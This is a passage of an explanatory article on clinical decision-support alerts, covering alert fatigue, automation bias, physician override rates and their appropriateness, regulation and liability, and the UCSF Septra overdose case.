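# Alert fatigue and the loss of tacit clinical expertise when physicians must validate or override algorithms

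## What are clinical alerts, and why must physicians check them?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, reminders, risk estimates or suggestions. An alert is a message from this software meant to get the clinician's attention. Many alerts appear in the electronic health record, the program physicians use to write orders and read results. The physician still makes the decision, and can accept the alert or override it by going ahead anyway.

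A physician can dismiss a correct warning. This becomes more likely with alert fatigue, in which physicians respond less to alerts, even important ones, because they see too many or too many are irrelevant. Physicians can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, by following a wrong recommendation or trusting the absence of an alert despite evidence that the software is wrong. Over years of working alongside algorithms, they may lose the skill they need to notice such errors. Researchers have studied alert fatigue mostly in prescribing software and skill loss mostly in software that reads images, so a finding about one kind of system may not hold for the other.

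Suppose a physician wants to prescribe propranolol to prevent a patient's migraines. She enters the drug and dose and signs the order. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, the software checks the drug against the patient's recorded diagnoses and finds asthma. It applies a stored rule that patients with asthma should not get propranolol, because it is a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of drug that can narrow the airways. An alert opens over the order, showing the drug, the diagnosis and the risk, with buttons to cancel or continue. The physician knows that the asthma entry dates from one winter of wheezing in childhood, that breathing tests last year were normal, and that the patient has taken propranolol before without trouble. She clicks to continue and picks "benefit outweighs risk" from a short list of reasons.

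All of this might take five seconds. Another physician, late in a shift full of such alerts, could make the same clicks without reading a word, and the two overrides would look identical in the log. A reviewer has to go back to the patient's chart to tell which was an appropriate override, meaning one that independent reviewers judge clinically right.

### Kinds of alert

The propranolol warning is a drug alert. Drug alert software compares a new order with the patient's other medicines, allergies, diagnoses and test results. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which decision support it regulates as a medical device, gives many examples. They include the warning about asthma and beta-blockers and a flag for low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more toxic when potassium is low.

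A care reminder concerns something that nobody has ordered yet, such as a mammogram, a vaccine, or the blood test that shows a diabetic patient's average sugar level. Postponing one usually does little harm, and a physician who sees it during an unrelated visit may have good reason to wait. Drug alerts and care reminders mostly follow rules that people wrote and others can read.

Risk scores are harder to interpret. A risk score is a prediction model's estimate of how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition, such as sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model combines many items from the patient's record into one number, and an alert appears when that number passes a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the alert catches more sick patients but also interrupts physicians more often about healthy ones.

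Other software marks images by drawing a box around a possible growth on a colonoscopy video or a suspicious patch on a mammogram. Some products also grade how serious the finding looks. The physician can check a mark by looking at that spot, but checking an unmarked image means searching all of it as if the software were not there.

The newest kind is the written suggestion, in which a large language model (a system that generates text) proposes a diagnosis or treatment plan. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that a written diagnosis takes much more effort to check than a marked region, because testing it requires much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided. No trial has tested this, but it is plausible. If it is true, physicians would have the most trouble checking the advice that reads most fluently.

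Hospitals can also choose how much an alert interrupts the physician. An interruptive alert, such as the propranolol window, stops work until the physician responds. A passive alert appears beside the order as coloured text or an icon, and the physician may never look at it. A hard stop blocks the order and cannot be dismissed, so the physician has to change the order or get approval another way. A hospital could deliver the asthma rule in any of these forms. A passive note would have taken none of the physician's time but might have gone unread, while a hard stop would have delayed a drug that this patient had already taken safely.

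### How many alerts are correct?

Three measures describe how well an alert separates patients who have a condition from those who do not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert appears. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom no alert appears. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. A physician who sees an alert needs the positive predictive value, because she does not yet know whether her patient has the condition.

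An alert can have high sensitivity and high specificity but a low positive predictive value. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and an alert for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The alert would appear for 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition, and falsely for 98 of the 980 who don't.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
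| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 16 divided by 114, or 14%. Six out of seven alerts are false. In general, with *p* for the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The problem comes from *p*, the share of patients who have the condition. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients had it, the same software would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 67%. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a product's sensitivity and specificity alone how often its physicians will see false alarms. It also needs to know how common the condition is among its patients.

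Even if the software in the first example caught all 20 sick patients, its positive predictive value would rise only to 17%. Raising its specificity from 90% to 99% instead would increase that value to 62%, because the false alerts come from the large healthy group. But the usual way to raise a given model's specificity is to raise its alert threshold, which would make the software miss more than the 4 sick patients it missed before.

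Those 4 patients matter for automation bias. When the software gives no alert, it is right 882 times out of 886 (over 99%), so a physician can come to rely on the absence of an alert. But a physician who relied on it entirely would miss a fifth of the patients who have the condition.

Real products can do worse than the invented one. Sánchez cites an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. An alert with a predictive value of 12% or 14% can still be useful. If a check takes a minute and the condition can kill within hours, seven checks to find one true case may be worthwhile. Whether they remain worthwhile depends on how many alerts arrive and on whether physicians still check them.

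### Who requires a physician to check?

In the United States, the FDA's rules about checking apply to software makers. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets that exemption in its current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, such as practice guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. And it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

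For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the intended patients, the inputs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what data the software has on the patient and which expected data are missing. One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails on these points and therefore remains a device. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but physicians cannot see which items it took from the record or which ones led to the recommendation. They also get too little detail about the test data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

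The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The agency links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when decisions are urgent. It distinguishes errors of commission (following incorrect advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came). According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the 2026 version dropped most of the earlier language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, but added language about urgency to the fourth.

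A warning about asthma and propranolol can fall outside device regulation because a physician can look up the reason for it, but sepsis alarms and marks on mammograms remain regulated. Regulators therefore oversee the products whose alerts leave the least time for a check, but this oversight does not give the physician at the bedside any more time. The guidance is also non-binding, and its criterion concerns whether the software makes it possible for physicians to check an alert, without obliging them to do so.

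Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular case to disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

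Neither article limits how many alerts one person may have to oversee. In a related criticism, *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for hospitals, where a physician can understand automation bias and still, with forty patients, have too little time to check every alert.

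These duties do not apply yet, either. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, rules for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety law, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Most medical AI falls under the later date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national oversight bodies, and to a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the trade association's disappointment that medical technologies stayed under the high-risk rules at all, since it wanted them regulated only under medical device law.

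### Liability for following and for overriding

The pressure on individual physicians today comes from negligence law, which measures them against the customary standard of care. Sánchez, drawing on a 2019 article by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, points out that it is not yet customary to use AI, or negligent not to. In the meantime, a physician may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one.

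Under the Bolam test in English law, clinicians are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. In its summary for medical cases, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects the Bolam test to remain central.

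A physician who reasonably relied on a tool that gave wrong advice can argue that she breached no duty, which would defeat the claim against her. She risks a finding of negligence if she did not understand the tool or did not properly oversee its output. The patient could instead bring a claim against the company behind the software, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is poorly suited to software. Clyde & Co think a chatbot probably falls outside the Act, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might fall within it. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in negligence cases, objects to this gap and, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, fears that clinicians could end up bearing all the legal responsibility for a defective system.

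Liability for rejecting correct advice is less settled. The taskforce's closest example is a radiologist who declines to use a system that is good at finding tumours, and who may face criticism if that choice does not withstand logical analysis. A physician who overrides a correct alert would presumably face the same test, including whether responsible colleagues would have dismissed the alert for the same patient. The claimant must also prove that proper care would have prevented the harm. Clyde & Co note that this may be difficult where nobody can reconstruct what the AI would have produced. It should be somewhat easier after an override, because the log may already contain the advice and the time the physician clicked to dismiss it.

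When a physician works for the National Health Service (NHS), the NHS trust also has its own duty of care to the patient, which it cannot pass on to a supplier. NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, considers claims far more likely to be brought against the treating organisation than the developer, and its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI. It tells clinicians always to check an AI result before basing a clinical decision on it, and to document any reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. It acknowledges that no case law has yet clarified the standard of care.

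Courts may soon have the chance to clarify it. According to Sánchez, Daniel Sokol reported in the *BMJ* in September 2026 that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming the use of AI as a possible factor in a patient's care, and that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had received referrals about misuse of AI. These are allegations so far, and Sánchez doesn't say how many there are. The claims are probably a tiny part of the 15,236 new clinical claims that Solicitors Journal's *NHS Resolution faces rising clinical claims* reports for England in 2025/26.

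Sokol advises that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than the fact that the system produced it. Physicians make such decisions partly through tacit clinical expertise, a skill in recognising and judging cases that comes from experience and cannot be fully put into words. A physician may therefore be right to override an alert but struggle to write down the reason a court would expect.

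## How often do physicians override alerts, and how often are they right?

Physicians override most of the drug alerts they see. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports 3.1 million drug interaction alerts at ten US health care organisations in 2016. Physicians and other prescribers overrode 91% of them, with rates ranging from 65% at one organisation to 95% at two others. How alarming these rates are depends on how many of the overrides were wrong.

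### Why are there so many alerts?

Interaction alerts are common partly because a US government incentive programme for electronic health records required software to check for interactions. According to Wright and colleagues, the evidence for these checks was weaker than for some other kinds of decision support, such as adjusting doses to kidney function. But the checks were easy to add because hospitals could use ready-made databases of interacting drugs.

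A commercial database has to serve many hospitals, so it contains warnings that any one hospital may find useless. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had spent years removing such warnings from its home-built record system before it switched to a commercial one in May 2015. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared the last three months of 2011 with the same months of 2015 in three of the hospital's intensive care units. Medication orders fell from 42,097 to 36,800, but overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, or from about 2 to 15 per 100 orders. Interaction alerts made up 94% of the increase, and prescribers overrode 97.0% of them in 2015, up from 72.9% in 2011.

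The hospital lost most of its tailoring when it switched systems. The new system's kidney rules also produced warnings about intravenous potassium and magnesium, even for single doses under the hospital's own protocol. The old system had shown each alert as the physician ordered the drug, but the new one showed all the alerts together when she signed the orders, and she could override several at once.

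The comparison has weaknesses. The two periods are four years apart, and the old system's interaction count leaves out its most severe alerts, which were hard stops, and its mildest, which prescribers never saw. Counting those would narrow the gap, but Wong and colleagues expect it would remain large.

Fear of leaving out a warning probably adds to the number of alerts. If a hospital or vendor removes a warning and a patient then suffers the harm it described, the removal is easy to blame, while an injury caused by too many warnings is much harder to trace. I infer this from the incentives and know of no vendor that has documented such a motive, but hospitals do consider lawsuits when they design alerts. Wright and colleagues list possible malpractice claims among the common reasons for recording why a physician overrode an alert.

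Many rules also use too little information about the patient. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024), a study at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, attributes some false interaction alerts to fixed, overly broad time windows. At Brigham, the software warned about two blood thinners when a physician was replacing one with the other, because the first was still listed as active. It also produced many allergy alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol). Researchers examined 99 of these alerts that prescribers had overridden, and only 10 involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others involved combination products, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, so the other ingredient may have caused the original reaction.

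### How much do override rates vary?

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) provides the broadest recent estimate for interaction alerts. It is a preprint, submitted to *JMIR Human Factors* in November 2025 and apparently still unpublished. The review includes 44 studies and gives a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

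Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lowest rate comes from a three-year study of a 793-bed teaching hospital by Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Poly and colleagues list its rate as 46.2% across six types of alert, but the study's own summary gives 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. A hospital's override rate can therefore be high or low depending on which alerts it counts.

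Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the rate for individual alert types often differed greatly from that average. The table shows their results alongside the ranges from the review by Poly and colleagues, which is also the source of the 62% figure for interactions.

| Alert type | Overridden, range across studies | Overrides judged appropriate, range across studies | Overrides judged appropriate, Nanji's inpatients |
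|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% | 62% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% | not given |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% | 2.2% |

Physicians were usually right to override allergy alerts. In Nanji's hospital, only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-function alerts were appropriate, well below the range in the review, even though the review includes that study. For interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%, which is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it about physicians in general.

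### How do reviewers judge an override?

Reviewers usually agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their clinical experience, and then read the charts. In one of the most thorough reviews, Adrian Wong and colleagues at Brigham studied overrides in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Two clinical pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides. They considered, for instance, whether the patient had tolerated the drug before, already took it at home, or was receiving it for comfort at the end of life. If they could not resolve a disagreement by discussion, they consulted a physician.

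The pharmacists found 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Their kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, was 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wong told HealthLeaders, a trade publication, that prescribers override alerts frequently and that "often these are done appropriately".

A high kappa shows that two people applied the same criteria consistently, but another hospital might reasonably choose different criteria. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues examined interaction alerts in Boston-area primary care practices. They counted an override as inappropriate if the two drugs together raised the risk of any of several harms, such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. They reviewed charts in detail only for the remaining overrides, so an override for a risky combination would have been counted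 as inappropriate even if the physician had a good reason for it.

The share of overrides judged appropriate can also depend on which overrides a study samples. Slight and colleagues sampled overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and found 68.2% appropriate. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, also sampled frequent overriders heavily, and their reviewers knew they might be reviewing those prescribers' decisions. According to Poly and colleagues, that study found only 29.4% of overrides appropriate.

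Hindsight can bias the result in either direction. A reviewer has time to read the whole chart, including test results that arrived after the order, while the physician may have had only a few seconds. But the physician may also have known something that nobody wrote down. In the propranolol example, a reviewer who found the old asthma diagnosis but no record of last year's breathing tests might well have called a sensible override a mistake.

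The quality of the alerts is the most misleading influence on the share of overrides judged appropriate, because a hospital can raise that share by adding bad alerts. Poly and colleagues include two studies of Brigham's intensive care units, one from before the switch to the commercial system and one from after it. Reviewers judged 27% of the overrides of kidney alerts appropriate under the old system and 87.5% under the new one. A change in the alerts is a more likely explanation than physicians becoming three times better at dismissing them. The old rules were specific, so dismissing an alert was usually a mistake, whereas about half the overrides in the later study concerned potassium, magnesium and other electrolytes, mostly alerts of no clinical importance.

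### What do recorded reasons say?

Many systems ask physicians to choose a reason when they override an alert. At the ten organisations that Wright and colleagues studied, "will monitor" and similar promises made up 40% of the recorded reasons for overriding interaction alerts. Monitoring makes sense for some combinations. For example, if an antibiotic strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, a physician can prescribe both and test the patient's clotting more often. But at nine of the ten organisations, choosing this reason did not help the physician order the test, so she had to remember to order it separately.

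Slight and colleagues looked at 121 overrides that had passed their first screening and carried the reason "will monitor as recommended". They found the right test within a set time, such as two weeks for a digoxin level, in 43 of them (35.5%). Across all 338 overrides that passed the screening, prescribers had done what their reason implied, or had a sound basis for it, in 214. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the share of appropriate overrides in the full sample of 496 from 68% to 43%.

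Seven of the ten organisations in the study by Wright and colleagues offered override reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because they used one list for every type of drug alert. Prescribers chose these reasons almost 85,000 times, dismissing warnings about two interacting drugs with explanations like "patient is NOT pregnant". The lists ranged from 3 to 100 choices, and Wright and colleagues suspect that many people pick the first item, or any item, to get on with the order.

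The recorded reason for an override is therefore poor legal evidence of what a physician was thinking, particularly if she had weighed several things about the patient but had to choose from a list of only three phrases.

### Do inappropriate overrides lead to more harm?

The six-unit study at Brigham also looked for adverse drug events. The researchers could do this only when the patient had received the drug, which happened after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. One reviewer summarised the relevant parts of each chart, and two others decided whether the drug had caused harm, without knowing whether the pharmacists had judged the override appropriate.

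They found 56 potential or definite events, with 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and the severity of organ failure, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

It is tempting to combine these rates with the share of overrides that were inappropriate. For every 100 overrides, that would give:

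- 18.4 inappropriate overrides × 16.5% = 3.0 events
- 81.6 appropriate overrides × 2.74% = 2.2 events

At these rates, the fifth of overrides that were inappropriate would account for 58% of the harm if patients were equally likely to receive the drug after either kind of override. The study's totals show that they were not. Applying the two rates to all 2,448 overrides gives about 129 events, more than twice as many as the reviewers found.

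The rates and the total of 56 events are consistent only if about 80 of the 1,636 overrides after which patients received the drug were inappropriate. Those 80 would account for about 13 events, or roughly a quarter, and the other 43 or so would have followed overrides that the pharmacists considered appropriate. This estimate also implies that patients received the drug after fewer than one in five inappropriate overrides, compared with nearly four in five appropriate ones.

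A second study, in the same hospital's intensive care units, found this pattern directly. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts. Patients received the drug after 791 of 1,259 appropriate overrides (63%), but after only 20 of 159 inappropriate ones (13%). The researchers suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught many of the errors in time. Ten of the 11 adverse events followed appropriate overrides, and the researchers judged all ten non-preventable. Among overrides after which the patient received the drug, the adverse event rate was higher for inappropriate overrides (5.0 per 100) than for appropriate ones (1.3 per 100), but the higher rate reflects a single event among 20 patients.

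An inappropriate override seems more dangerous if the drug reaches the patient, but in this hospital the drug usually didn't. Fewer inappropriate overrides would prevent some of the harm but not most of it, because intensive care patients often need drugs that are risky even when a physician prescribes them well.

Even the sixfold difference calls for some caution. Of the 56 events, 52 were only potential, meaning something other than the drug could have caused them. Of all 56 events, 36 were a long QTc interval, a delay on the heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. The researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an event, whether or not the patient had symptoms. They also used the QTc before treatment to help judge whether an override was appropriate. A patient who started with a long interval was probably more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate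 and to exceed 500 milliseconds, so the method may explain part of the association.

Blame was hard to assign in the worst case. The patient arrived with a QTc of 535 ms and was receiving ritonavir, an HIV drug, and quetiapine, an antipsychotic. A prescriber overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the ritonavir. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override.

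### What can an override rate show?

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, judged whether alerts were appropriate separately from whether physicians' responses were, which most studies do not do. They studied the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, where the alerts were passive. Three clinicians reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode.

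| | Overridden | Followed | Response could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

By the usual measure, the physicians did very well, since 340 of their 355 overrides (96%) were justified. But if they had overridden all 382 alerts without reading any, 93% of those overrides would have been justified too. They followed only 46% of the 28 relevant alerts, but they were not dismissing alerts blindly, because they followed just 2% of the irrelevant ones. These numbers are small, and the reviewers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the response was right.

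The study also suggests that computer logs, the source of many override rates, can miss overrides. Of the 382 alerts, 182 came from cases that the log counted as accepted because the physician had changed or withdrawn the order. When the reviewers read the charts, they found that physicians had often placed the same order again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 alerts had in fact been overridden. An earlier study of the same department used logs alone and reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in this one. However, the hospital had changed its drug database between the two studies, and the later sample favoured alerts that physicians often overrode.

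An override rate is more informative when a hospital follows the same alert over time. At Brigham, prescribers overrode 73% of alerts about combining haloperidol with another QTc-prolonging drug under the old system and 96% under the new one. The pharmacology had not changed, so the hospital had good reason to check whether the new software's presentation of the warning or general alert fatigue explained the increase. A rate near 100% is also a good reason to review an alert, but it is not enough to decide whether to remove it, because the alert may be meant to protect the few patients for whom it is correct.

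Someone has to read patients' charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate, and few researchers report the result. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found that only three reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

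## Why do physicians stop paying attention to alerts?

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, swallowed 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A physician and a pharmacist had each dismissed an alert about the order. Robert Wachter, who led UCSF's medical service, interviewed the staff involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

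### The overdose, step by step

Garcia, a boy with a rare condition that causes repeated infections, was in hospital for a colonoscopy. He took one pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. According to the book review *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015), a pharmacist asked the resident (a physician in training) to change her first order so that the dose would be 160 mg. The ordering screen accepted doses in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept the unit used in the last entry. Her first order had been in milligrams per kilogram, so when she typed 160, meaning the whole dose, the screen recorded 160 mg per kilogram. One pill contains 160 mg, so she had ordered one pill for every kilogram he weighed.

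The resident and the pharmacist each dismissed an alert. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes the pharmacist sharing a room the size of a motor home with three colleagues while alerts came up on every other medication. He calls the alerts "unbelievably over-exuberant" and says that people stop paying attention to them.

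In earlier years a technician would have poured the pills from a jar, and Wachter thinks she would have stopped about halfway to ask what was going on. But UCSF now had a $7 million robot, which dispensed whatever the order specified.

Brooke Levitt, a nurse with ten months at the hospital who was working on an unfamiliar ward, was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner confirmed the dose. It could only check the pills against the order, so it would have confirmed any dose the physician and pharmacist had approved. Levitt's trust in it is an example of automation bias. The boy had a grand mal seizure, spent about an extra week in intensive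 care, and recovered.

Other patients have received overdoses after somebody dismissed a warning. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study that examined all antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. In many cases an overdose had reached the patient and caused symptoms. In an interview with the site, Wachter argued that when somebody ignores an important alert because they had 57 others that day, the technology has caused the harm, even if the alert was correct.

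### Three explanations

The resident and the pharmacist might have dismissed their alerts for different reasons. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two mechanisms that people often group together as alert fatigue.

One explanation is cognitive overload. A physician who gets many alerts while doing complicated work lacks the time or attention to pick out the relevant ones. If overload is the main cause, physicians should respond less when alerts arrive together or patients are complex, and respond better to the same alerts when they are less busy.

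The other is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure to an alert dulls the response to it. Physicians should then respond well to a new alert at first and steadily worse over time, even if it stays just as accurate. A temporary drop in workload would not help much, but redesigning the alert might.

A third possibility is that physicians learn from experience how often each kind of alert is right, and discount the unreliable kinds. Dismissing an alert would then be a judgement, and possibly a good one. If so, physicians would heed the kinds of alert that are usually right and ignore the others, even during the same shift. A redesign that didn't make alerts more accurate would help only until physicians noticed this.

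| Explanation | Response should fall when | Response should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive overload | more alerts arrive at once or the work gets harder | physicians have fewer alerts or more time |
| Desensitisation | the same alert keeps appearing | the hospital redesigns or retires the alert |
| Discounting | more of the alerts turn out to be wrong | the alerts become more accurate |

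These causes are hard to separate in practice because one badly written rule can add to the number of alerts, repeat the same alert and be wrong most of the time.

### When does it pay to follow an alert?

Discounting can be rational, and some simple algebra shows when. Let *p* now be the alert's positive predictive value. Let *B* be the benefit of following a correct alert, and *C* the cost of following a false one, which includes wasted time and any harm from withholding a drug the patient needed. A physician who follows an alert without knowing whether it is correct gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Her average gain is:

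*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

If she ignores the alert, she neither gains nor loses by this measure. Following it therefore pays only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

In medical decision analysis, the same rule is called the treatment threshold, and it helps physicians decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

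Suppose that following a correct alert does nine times as much good as following a false one does harm, so *B* is 9 and *C* is 1. The threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If a physician gets 1,000 alerts and 50 are correct, the positive predictive value is 5%. Following them all would do 450 units of good and 950 of harm, so she does better to dismiss them all, even though she misses 50 real warnings. She need not be tired or careless to do this, but a reviewer who opened one of those 50 charts would see that she had dismissed a correct warning.

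She could also check each alert against the patient's record. The table is based on the assumption that this check always shows whether the alert is correct.

| What the physician does with 1,000 alerts | Correct alerts followed | False alerts followed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 50 | 950 | −500 |
| Dismisses all of them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows 5% of them at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | −25 |
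| Checks all of them, at a cost of 0.1 each | 50 | 0 | +350 |
| Checks all of them, at a cost of 0.5 each | 50 | 0 | −50 |

Checking an alert is better than dismissing it as long as the burden of checking is less than *p* × *B*, which is 0.45 here. On a calm ward, where that burden might be 0.1, the physician should check every alert. When a queue of patients is waiting, the burden might rise to 0.5, and dismissing every alert becomes the better policy. Overload and discounting can therefore work together, since time pressure makes it more burdensome to find out which alerts are right.

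People may behave like the random policy in the table. Ancker and colleagues suggest that response rates may reflect probability matching, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as it is right. A physician who did this with alerts that are right 5% of the time would follow one in twenty. She would do slightly worse than if she ignored them all, and would still miss nearly every real warning.

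An average can also hide a group of alerts that deserve attention. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 alerts concern doses at least ten times the usual maximum, and 18 of those 20 are correct, a positive predictive value of 90%. The physician could recognise these alerts by how far the dose exceeds the maximum, but if she has stopped reading alerts, she dismisses them with the rest. The Septra order belonged to such a group. Anyone who read that the dose was 39 times too high would have had good reason to stop, but dismissing dose alerts unread may have caused the resident no problems until then.

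Checking an alert takes the physician's time but mostly benefits the patient, so a physician who considered only her own time would dismiss too many alerts.

*Improving Patient Safety by Combating Alert Fatigue* (2016) cites a study in which it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event. If each alert takes ten seconds, that is about 55 minutes of physicians' time per event, which seems worthwhile for a hospital. It would not feel worthwhile to the physicians, who would see 330 alerts that prevented nothing. They would rarely learn which alert had helped, because a patient who avoids a drug reaction looks like any other patient. They could come to believe that the alerts are useless even if the hospital is right to keep them.

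### What predicted acceptance in New York clinics?

Ancker and colleagues tested the overload and desensitisation explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 care reminders and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

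The researchers used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones, because nobody could read the charts behind 1.6 million alerts to see which were useful. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year, and assumed that repeats seldom add information. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats. The researchers measured workload by the number of patients and encounters per year, and work complexity by the number of alerts per encounter and how many illnesses the patients had.

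Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per encounter. For example, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per encounter and about 10% with two more. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance. The number of patients or encounters per year made no difference to acceptance. Clinicians with sicker patients accepted fewer reminders, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the other factors.

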